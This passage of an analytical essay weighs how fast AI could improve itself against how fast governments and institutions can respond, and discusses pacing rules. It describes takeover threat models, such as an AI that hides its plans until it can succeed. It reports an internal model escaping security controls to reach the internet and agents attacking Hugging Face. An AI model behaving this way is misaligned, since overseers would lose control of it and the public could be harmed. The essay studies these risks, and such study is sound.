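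In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier replied that although gradual progress doesn't make people safe, the book doesn't adequately address a strong argument that they might be fine because of it. MacAskill made a related point in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He asked how anyone can be so confident that present safety work, if it is insufficient rather than irrelevant, will remain insufficient even with extra time and the help of AI systems of about human ability.

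Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that AI has a fatal fault, and each round of testing and repair on weaker systems cuts that chance by a fifth. The chance falls to 58 per cent after two rounds and about 10 per cent after ten, so speed matters a great deal because it determines how many rounds there is time for. But if each round cuts the chance by only a hundredth, it is still 81 per cent after ten rounds, and going slowly achieves little. Both cases allow only one real test, and they differ in how much practice on weaker systems helps. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect claim that it helps very little, while Collier and MacAskill think it may help a lot.

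Harms gives a good reason why spending more time studying weaker systems might help little. An AI system too weak to take over has no reason to plan a takeover, because the plan would fail. It may behave well for that reason alone, and the first system strong enough to succeed may be the first to try. Behaviour could then change suddenly even though capability had grown smoothly, and people would not see the problem directly in weaker systems, however long they studied them.

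But this is only a possibility, and Harms himself says it is hard to predict whether the first dangerous system will closely resemble its predecessors. Researchers can also look for warning signs short of an attempted takeover, such as deception in tests or differences between what a model writes and what its internal activity shows. A review in Lawfare says the book leaves three questions open, including what will happen before the first superhuman system is built. Speed has most of its effect in that period, so the argument makes speed less important only if the book is right that people will learn too little during that time.

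### Losing influence without a jump

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and co-authors, describes how people could lose control to AI gradually, with no single moment of takeover. As Forethought explains the argument, governments, economies and cultures have so far needed people to take part. If AI systems become better at each role, people may voluntarily hand over influence a little at a time until they have lost control. A company that insists on human managers might lose business to one that doesn't, and competition could push everyone to replace people with AI even if most people ended up worse off.

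*Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* tells a similar story about a favourable case, in which AI is more or less under control at first, property rights survive and the Earth is a protected zone. The essay still concludes, with moderate confidence, that ordinary people and most of their interests would die out within decades. In its scenario, AI systems coordinate through an advanced economy that ordinary people are too slow or not clever enough to join. This is also a gap in speed, but it is between how fast people and AI act, and it would persist even if AI stopped improving.

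The best reply to these arguments is that people have time to reverse slow changes. Voters could notice that they were losing influence, and legislators could reserve certain decisions for people. A process that takes 30 years spans seven or eight national elections, so it doesn't seem inescapable.

People may have time to adapt and still not use it. Leaded petrol stayed on sale for almost a century despite early warnings. Each transfer of a job or a decision to AI might benefit whoever made it, so nobody would have a strong reason to be the first to stop. People might also have less power to object after each step. A government that collects most of its taxes from workers has to care whether they are healthy and educated. If AI companies paid most of the taxes instead, workers who wanted a change of policy would have less to bargain with.

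The lag formula covers this case because it depends only on the ratio of response time to doubling time. If AI's share of some kind of influence doubled every ten years and people took 57 years to respond, the share would grow in that time by the same factor as a capability that doubled every seven months would during the passage of the AI Act. The remedy would have to be different, though, because slowing AI down further would help little if nobody had begun to respond. People would need some way to agree on which decisions to keep for themselves, and a reason to stick to the agreement when competitors did not.

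### Steady progress and explosions

Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, argued in November 2026 that it isn't obvious why an intelligence explosion would be more dangerous than the rapid progress already under way, or how people would tell the two apart. In about three years, AI went from being unable to add numbers reliably to solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody calls that an explosion. Smith expects progress at the current rate to make AI superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

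His argument usefully counters the idea that people can relax if self-improvement stalls, but it is less convincing as a claim that the difference doesn't matter. Chan and colleagues describe an intelligence explosion as a "qualitative shift" from the fast but largely steady progress of recent years. Using estimates of the returns to research from three areas of AI, they calculate that progress could become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation, if the returns held up and no other bottleneck appeared. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

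MacAskill's best guess, in the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is milder. He expects the first year after AI takes over all AI research to bring three to five years of progress at the current rate, though he gives a much larger explosion a 10 to 20 per cent chance. At the speed he expects, the eight months it took to postpone part of the AI Act would bring two to three years of progress.

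Whether Smith is right depends on how long the response in question takes. Suppose steady progress takes AI from human level to far beyond it in five years, while an explosion does it in five months. An institution that needs eight months to notice a problem and correct it could make seven corrections in five years and none in five months, so the two cases are very different for it. A legislature that needs 40 months to pass a law could pass one in five years but would not have time to learn from its effects and pass another, so steady progress would be almost as bad for it as an explosion.

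## Would institutions be outpaced? The main positions

Whether institutions could keep up depends on which forecast of AI progress is right. Forecasters disagree mainly about which step is hardest to speed up. The table sorts their positions by that step and, for each position, lists the signs we would expect if it were correct.

| Position | Hardest step to speed up | Signs to expect |
|---|---|---|
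| A sudden jump in one project | Finding a key improvement in how AI thinks | Modest economic effects, then an abrupt change |
| Smooth but very fast progress | Research, until AI can do it | AI doing more of the research every year |
| Growth across the whole economy | Making and combining many small innovations | Many firms speeding up together |
| Slow diffusion | Changing how organisations work | A wide gap between what AI can do and what people use it for |
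| No explosive loop | Having ideas that current AI cannot have | Smaller gains at a rising cost |

### A sudden jump in one project

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated takeoff in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Yudkowsky expected a single project's AI to go from unremarkable to far smarter than anything else within weeks or even hours. He thought past growth was a poor guide because people had accumulated knowledge and tools for thousands of years while their brains hardly changed, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would get better at making further improvements.

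Yudkowsky defended a similar view in 2021 against Paul Christiano, who had argued that somebody will build a slightly weaker AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one, and that the weaker AI would already transform the world. Yudkowsky accepted that every breakthrough has precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology must have even a tenth of the effect. Chimpanzee brains, for example, share most of the design of human brains, but chimpanzees have made no comparable progress towards reaching the Moon.

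Like Harms, Yudkowsky thought an AI's behaviour could change abruptly. An AI that could hide only 95 per cent of its plans would wait, while one that could hide all of them might act immediately.

Institutions would get almost no warning of such a jump. Yudkowsky expected the world economy to grow at about its usual pace until a much stronger system arrived, partly because slow trials and approvals would hold back the use of weaker AI, as they do with vaccines.

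Christiano's best answer to the chimpanzee comparison is that evolution never selected chimpanzees for building technology, so a small change in the brain could produce a huge change in that ability. AI developers do select for usefulness, and with many of them searching, a small change with enormous benefits is unlikely to stay hidden until one project finds it. The fairly steady rise of Epoch's index supports his view, although it can't rule out a jump at a level nobody has reached. Yudkowsky's view is also hard to test, because even if he is right, the world could look ordinary until shortly before the end.

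Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one prediction to compare, on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of 8 per cent and Yudkowsky more than 16. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. Since Yudkowsky had thought this about twice as likely, a reader who had considered Christiano's view three times as plausible as Yudkowsky's should now consider it only one and a half times as plausible. But the two systems succeeded within days of each other, which looks more like the close competition Christiano expected than a jump in one project.

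### Smooth but very fast progress

Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still last only a few years. He thought that policymakers would have some time to understand AI and respond, but that they could easily fail unless they prepared in advance. He and Yudkowsky disagree more about how much warning institutions would get than about whether they would need it.

Tom Davidson built a detailed model of this kind of takeoff in 2023, when he worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His central estimate was that it would take about three years to go from AI that could do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He estimated that AI would be far better than people at almost all mental work 1 to 12 months after that. Both job thresholds refer to AI's ability, so employers might still be using people for many of those jobs.

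Davidson's model ranks AI systems by the effective compute it takes to train them. He guessed that AI able to do every job would need about 10,000 times as much as AI able to do a fifth of them, though he allowed for anything from ten to a billion times. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, this increase would take four years. Davidson estimates a shorter time because, in his model, early successes attract investment and AI does a growing share of the research.

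Davidson's model allows for bottlenecks. Its setting for how easily one input can replace another corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.67. In Whitfill and Wu's analysis, a value that low rules out an explosion on fixed hardware, but in Davidson's model the supply of hardware keeps growing.

The model has 16 main inputs and about 50 others, and many of them are guesses. Someone who thinks that extra researchers mostly get in each other's way, or that a few slow tasks delay all the others, can choose values that produce no explosion. Davidson's guess that heavy investment would start around 2034 looks wrong, because Chan and colleagues report that AI companies are already deploying more capital, as a share of American national output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. His dates were therefore probably too late, though this is little evidence of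 how long a takeoff would last.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In it, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by December. The fictional company at the centre of the story uses its best models for its own research before selling them, so progress that is smooth inside the company comes as a shock to everyone else.

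The group has since revised its dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, a time horizon of 16 hours, the longest METR could reliably measure in May 2026, would grow to a working month in about 14 months. Naam's finding that OpenAI's real tasks had fallen behind *AI 2027* counts against the scenario's dates but is weaker evidence about the length of the takeoff.

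Chan and colleagues' September 2026 paper has unusually prominent authors. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that they include OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from the research centre GovAI, warns that new developments "could arrive much faster than society can adapt" to their risks. According to the paper, legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up, so governments that waited for the dangerous capabilities to appear would start too late.

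The paper's central calculation, in which progress becomes ten times as fast in about 18 months, depends heavily on λ, which is uncertain. Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine take about 17 months. But in Jones's model, λ cannot exceed 1. The next table varies λ while keeping the ratio of λ to β the same, so r is about 1.4 in every row.

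| λ | β | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | about 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | about 23 months |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | about 37 months |

Lowering λ to 0.6 more than doubles the time. Even so, progress would become ten times as fast in less time than it took to pass the AI Act.

All three rows assume that r stays above 1 and that nothing else slows progress. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is uncertain. The estimates of r come from three areas of AI research, and in two of them the 90 per cent range extends below 1. The paper has no direct evidence on how far long training runs would delay progress, and no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. Chan and colleagues also accept that AI might become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time.

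### Growth across the whole economy

Hanson answered Yudkowsky in 2008 with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools for making better tools. If self-reinforcing improvement were enough, such a company could work in private until it could take over much of the world economy. Real toolmakers don't do this because they rely on thousands of innovations from other firms and gain more by trading than by keeping everything to themselves. Hanson expected the same of AI companies because he thought intelligence consisted of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, with no single insight that would improve them all.

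Robin Hanson envisages an economy of emulated minds that doubles every month, far too fast for parliaments and courts to keep up. But many firms would advance together, so each could still check the others, and property and contracts might survive. People would lose their jobs to machines, though no single project would gain control of everything.

If Hanson is right, we should see many companies with similar abilities, active trade in specialised AI, and output growing across the economy. The evidence so far is mixed. In his favour, several companies have built models of similar ability, and modern models learn from vast amounts of human writing, which fits his emphasis on accumulated knowledge.

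However, Hanson expected separate systems for different tasks, and a single model can now write software, translate and prove theorems. This is the most serious problem for his view, because if one general method improves many skills at once, a company that improves the method faster than its rivals could pull ahead in every field.

### Slow diffusion as a brake

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, offers the main alternative to these forecasts of rapid change. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the label allows for enormous change. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. In a Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that many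 bottlenecks lie between a more capable AI and its effects on the world, and he expects those effects to take decades.

In 2025 remarks quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan gives the example of ChatGPT, citing Sam Altman's figures on the use of reasoning models. On a given day, fewer than 1 per cent of free users and fewer than 7 per cent of paying users used them. That is a large gap between what was available and what people used. A company can close some gaps of this kind quickly by changing the default setting, but reorganising a hospital or a law firm takes much longer.

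Narayanan and Kapoor have since changed their position on self-improvement, or at least stated it more cautiously. In the remarks that O'Reilly quotes, Narayanan did not expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception to slow diffusion. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

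In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* was hard to find. The later exception for AI research comes close to one. Both sides can now accept that diffusion governs the pace of change unless AI research escapes its limits, but they disagree about how likely that is.

Narayanan thinks Anthropic's latest figures on the research that Claude leads bring a fast takeoff no nearer. He argues that automating tasks does not automate a whole process, and that automating a process need not speed up progress. Many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects something similar in AI research as automation approaches 100 per cent. AI would do whatever people can specify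 as a task, and people would do the work in between that is hard to specify.

He adds that individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and their ideas converge.

Narayanan's own team has some evidence of the human bottleneck. *At a glance*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, lists a 2026 report on two case studies of open-ended AI research. The agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. Two cases can show that agents had serious weaknesses in mid-2026, but they are little help in predicting how agents will perform in 2028. Narayanan himself accepts that the weaknesses might soon disappear.

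METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, is harder to fit with Narayanan's expectations, though a one-off doubling would still be compatible with a human bottleneck. If Claude came to lead nearly all of Anthropic's research and the pace rose no further, that would be strong evidence for his view. If the pace kept doubling, his exception would apply.

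### Acceleration behind closed doors

Slow public adoption might not slow the self-improvement loop much, because a company can use a model for its own research before releasing it. It might never release its most capable models.

Many researchers expect companies to hold back models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers what would happen to such models. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected a public release. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of 25 expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use.

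The most common reason against a public release, raised in 12 interviews, was that it would help competitors. In 10 interviews, researchers said that serving customers would use up scarce compute. But researchers in another 10 pointed out that companies need revenue and have to impress investors, which pushes them to release what they have.

Even if a company fully automated its research, effects elsewhere might take time. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in July 2025, identifies two factors that would determine the delay. These are how much data an AI system needs to learn an unfamiliar job and how far a field relies on trial and error, where each experiment depends on the results of the last. An AI system that had mastered AI research might still need years of laboratory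 work to make a new material. If it could learn from a few examples and practise in simulation, the delay could be short.

Slow diffusion protects people best from changes that need their cooperation, such as replacing staff or reorganising a factory. It protects them much less from a cyberattack or an agent that escapes from a test, because these can do damage without anyone adopting anything. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI.

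Slow adoption can leave institutions worse off. A ministry that adopts AI late will also be late to use it for defence, and its staff will have less experience of what AI can do. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI research inside a company speeds up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside it. Yudkowsky's forecast that the economy would look ordinary before the end would then be roughly right for outsiders, even if Christiano was right about smooth progress within the company.

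### No explosive loop

Other critics doubt that AI can drive its own improvement for long. The best known is Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. They learn mainly from text, which he thinks leaves them with a poor understanding of the physical world and little ability to plan.

LeCun has also argued that language models' errors build up as they generate an answer. If each token has a probability e of sending the answer off course, and the model cannot recover, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1 per cent, this probability is about 37 per cent for 100 tokens and 0.004 per cent for 1,000.

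The weak point in LeCun's argument is the assumption that a model cannot recover from a mistake. Agents now run their code, see that it fails and fix it, which is how they can finish tasks that take a person many hours. An AI system also doesn't need a good understanding of the physical world to improve training software. The argument is stronger against the claim that today's methods will lead to superintelligence than against the claim that AI can speed up research. LeCun thinks other designs could eventually reach human level, so he does not rule out a later takeoff.

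In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues on empirical grounds that, sixty years after Good's paper, no AI system had shown sustained self-improvement without human help. In experiments meant to produce it, systems improved modestly for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and people had devised every major advance in AI design from 2023 to 2025. El Louadi also argues that progress was getting more expensive. Annual research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

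The MMLU figures are much weaker evidence than they appear, because no model can score above 100. A rise from 44 to 60.1 is 16.1 points and a rise from 88 to 91.6 is only 3.6, but they remove similar shares of the errors, 29 and 30 per cent. The absence of self-improvement up to November 2025 is better evidence, but it predates METR's findings at Anthropic. People still direct the company's research, so El Louadi's point about sustained improvement without human help holds for now.

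Some critics also distrust the evidence because of who supplies it. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic redacted what METR had found most useful while preparing to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company in that position gains from a reputation for extraordinary progress. This is a good reason to want independent evidence, but it does not show that the progress is unreal.

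Critics who hold a milder version of this position accept that the loop exists but think it is too weak to sustain itself. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong. If these critics are right, the present acceleration should fade as the easy gains run out, and people should keep supplying the most important new ideas. Institutions would then have to adapt to a succession of useful products, which they have done before.

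### What researchers say when asked

Of the available studies, the one by Field and colleagues is the most relevant to institutions. "Adaptation lag", the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it, came up in 17 of the 25 interviews. Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, so many of the researchers were worried about a possibility they also doubted. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

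These numbers do not show what AI researchers in general believe, because the sample was not random and only 14 per cent of the 182 people invited took part. Seven of the interviewees worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before and nine were academics. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the evidence of acceleration appeared. The figure of 17 counts interviews in which the subject came up, so some of the other eight people might have agreed if asked directly.

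Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing ever more advanced AI, "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities", with the process eventually continuing without people. Exponential growth can be slow, so someone could accept this definition and still expect institutions to keep up.

In the interviews, most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff said their colleagues regularly discussed self-improvement and managers encouraged these discussions. One PhD student said an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers may know more because they see unreleased models. But people who already believe in fast progress are also more likely to join these companies, which benefit when investors believe in it.

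In 2022, AI Impacts surveyed 738 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, about 17 per cent of those it contacted. Some of them read an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median respondent thought there was "about an even chance" that this was broadly correct. Respondents were given no counterargument, which may have raised the figure. Their answers also don't measure how likely they thought it was that AI would do nearly all research and development.

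Estimates of when AI will reach a given level also depend on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues report that the wording can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a standing panel in April and May 2026 and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its definition of artificial general intelligence required AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. Even if AI doesn't reach that level until 2050, it could automate AI research much earlier, and the panel's answers don't indicate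 how fast progress would be on the way.

### Why the same evidence persuades both sides

Better data might not end the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same figures often reach very different conclusions. The CSET workshop brought company researchers, officials, academics and forecasters together for a day and a half to find out why. Participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected AI to advance rapidly to far beyond human ability, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in some important areas.

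Toner and colleagues found that they often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how research works. In one, each automated task speeds up the automation of the rest, until people are no longer involved. In another, AI takes over more and more of the research, but the returns are too small to keep progress accelerating. Others expect a few tasks that AI can't do to slow down all the rest, or expect automation to keep creating new kinds of work for people.

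Each group can explain away unwelcome results. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress blame a lack of general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress blame poor software that somebody will soon improve. When AI automates more research tasks, those who expect fast progress see the feedback loop getting stronger. Those who expect slow progress reply that these tasks were easy because people could describe them precisely and check the results, and that automating them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

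Some observations could separate the two views. If researchers at AI companies kept finding new kinds of work that AI could not do, that would support the view that humans will stay involved. If AI systems trained mainly for AI research quickly learned unrelated jobs from little data, the delay before they affected the outside world would probably be short. Companies could also disclose how far ahead their internal models are of the ones they sell.

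The most useful evidence about how close AI research is to full automation may come last. Toner and colleagues rank the tasks in AI research by level, from engineering to running experiments, proposing ideas and setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and they warn that much of the evidence about them may appear only shortly before full automation. A government that waited for this evidence might have only months for work that usually takes years.

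## Slowing AI or speeding up adaptation

A government with only months for work that usually takes years can try to gain more time or learn to work faster. In the lag formula, 2^(L/d), halving the speed of progress has the same effect as halving the response time. If a capability doubles every four months and the response takes two years, the capability grows 64-fold before the response arrives. Either change would reduce that growth to eightfold, and both together would reduce it to less than threefold.

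Slowing AI helps every institution at once, including those nobody has thought of reforming, but the slowdown lasts only as long as the companies building AI keep to it. Speeding up adaptation doesn't require rivals to agree, but it helps only with the kinds of problems people prepared for.

A short pause does less than either. If all AI progress stopped for six weeks while officials kept working, growth in this example would fall from 64-fold to about 49-fold.

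### Speed limits and waiting periods

The most direct way to slow AI is to limit how fast its capabilities may grow. Chan and colleagues recommend such a limit, and Ord's list of possible restrictions on self-improvement includes monthly limits and compulsory pauses at set levels of capability. Under a limit of 10 per cent a month, capability would take at least seven months to double and could grow at most tenfold in two years.

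Employees of leading AI companies argued for "pacing the frontier" in an open letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

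His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, much as bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democracies would also seek agreements with authoritarian states, as far as anyone could verify them.

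On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation. The most specific is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones.

Older models would continue the research in the meantime. Assuming capability grew steadily, the table shows how much more capable the newest model would be than the best model available for that research.

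| Waiting period | Capability doubles every 4 months | Capability doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 60 days | 1.4 times | 3.9 times |
| 90 days | 1.7 times | 7.8 times |

The rule therefore slows progress more when progress is faster. It also sets a minimum for Ord's generation time, which would rule out singular growth.

Its weak point is the phrase "significantly more capable", because a company that improved its models in many small steps might never trigger the wait. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) generously assumes that the rule would cover every small improvement from January 2027. In his model, a 60- to 90-day wait then delays the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of wide ranges. Lifland, a forecaster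 at the AI Futures Project, supports the rule but wants a longer wait.

He also wants to cap the compute that companies may use for AI research. Amodei would rather let the government block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland objects that the science of risk assessment is too immature to show whether a model is safe enough, so these decisions would rest on contested judgements.

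### Measuring the speed

A regulator must be able to measure AI progress to limit it, and benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring it. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could only estimate the company's speed-up at roughly 1.3 to 3 times, which is far too wide a range for enforcing a limit of 10 per cent a month.

A limit would also give companies close to it a reason to want low test scores, whereas they now want high ones. They could lower their scores by no longer tuning their models to the benchmark.

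OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company considers it the closest thing it has to an IQ score for models. The formula is:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and n is the number of tokens in the text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would score 4, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

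Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and it doesn't require new hard questions as models improve. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies calculate it in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Perplexity could also miss much of the progress that matters, because reinforcement learning can make a model far better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text.

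Generation time, the period from when a model starts helping with research to when its successor takes over, is easier to check. Companies could report these dates for each model, and auditors could compare them with internal records. Generation time is especially informative under Ord's analysis, but companies would need to report more than one figure, because scaffolds change much faster than pretrained models.

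Chan and colleagues want companies to report several indicators together, including how much of the research AI does, how fast capabilities are growing, how the company divides its research spending, and whether AI systems take part in high-stakes research decisions. Auditors embedded in the companies could notice, for example, that a company with flat benchmark scores had moved most of its compute into automated research. The auditors would still need someone to report to, and a law could require companies to show a regulator, in confidence, the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

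### What the companies have paused

Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei says the company wanted better alignment and protection for the model's weights, and that no incident prompted the decision. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. It will postpone pretraining again if it isn't satisfied in January. It is also testing a 14-day version of the waiting period.

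OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its most capable models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company said this set it back against competitors. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published a few hours after Amodei's second essay. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each successive threshold. According to UA.News, the statement doesn't specify what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

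Others have declined to slow down. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said in an interview reported the same day that "being at the frontier is priority zero" (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He also said that AI was already speeding up the development of Google's Gemini models, and that people would continue to oversee the process. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if the industry did. President Trump has also been sceptical of the need to slow down.

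It is hard to say how much Anthropic's delay has slowed AI development. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. In Lifland's model, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both could be right, because a company can lose customers when a product is late even if its research on later models stays on schedule. Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout a takeoff.

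Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. Outsiders never saw the original date, the company decides when its safety work is good enough, and its new products came out in September and November as usual. It also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus. This is a reason to believe the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators, who have begun work at Anthropic, could check later pauses directly.

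As of early December 2026, all these limits remain voluntary. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that control of Congress is about to change and that calls for new restrictions are growing. The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for AI incidents but not on the pace of development.

### Rivals and postponement

The usual objection to slowing down is that rivals would gain. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that waited 90 days while its rivals continued could lose its whole lead.

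A law would solve the problem within the United States by making every leading company wait. It would also settle a legal doubt, since competitors that agreed among themselves to slow down might be violating antitrust law. Some critics suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that would protect its position. That is a reason to examine the details of any bill, but a waiting period would most restrict the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic.

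Competition with China is a harder problem. On Lifland's figures, a 60- to 90-day wait would delay American companies by up to five months, which is most of a six-month lead. Amodei would protect the lead with export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

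Noah Smith objects in Noahpinion that slowing AI down would not achieve much even if everyone took part. If AI can set off an intelligence explosion at some level of capability, he argues, halving the speed of progress only delays the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Preventing it would take a complete halt, which he considers impossible. He also expects alignment research to fall behind as soon as the explosion begins, leaving superintelligent AI to decide its own alignment.

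Two extra years could still matter a great deal. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but he calls current ones "an almost endless gold mine of insight". With testing and repair every six months, two years would allow four more rounds. These would cut the chance of a fatal fault by 59 per cent if each round cut it by a fifth, but by only 4 per cent if each cut it by a hundredth. In the second case, Smith would be right that the delay was hardly worth having.

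Smith also overlooks that some rules would still work during an explosion. A waiting period slows the feedback itself, which is why Lifland finds a longer delay for the second milestone than for the first. But the longest delay he finds for a 90-day wait is about five months, so Smith is probably right that a rule this mild would not change the outcome by itself.

### Time before a capability spreads

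Slowing development is one way to gain time. Another is to use the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, which Helen Toner, a co-author of the CSET workshop report, called the "adaptation buffer" in 2025. At first only a few companies can afford to build a model with the new ability. Costs then fall until many others can, and trying to stop them becomes steadily less practical. Toner argues that governments should prepare before that happens.

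The length of the buffer depends on how quickly costs fall:

buffer in years = log(first cost ÷ affordable cost) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

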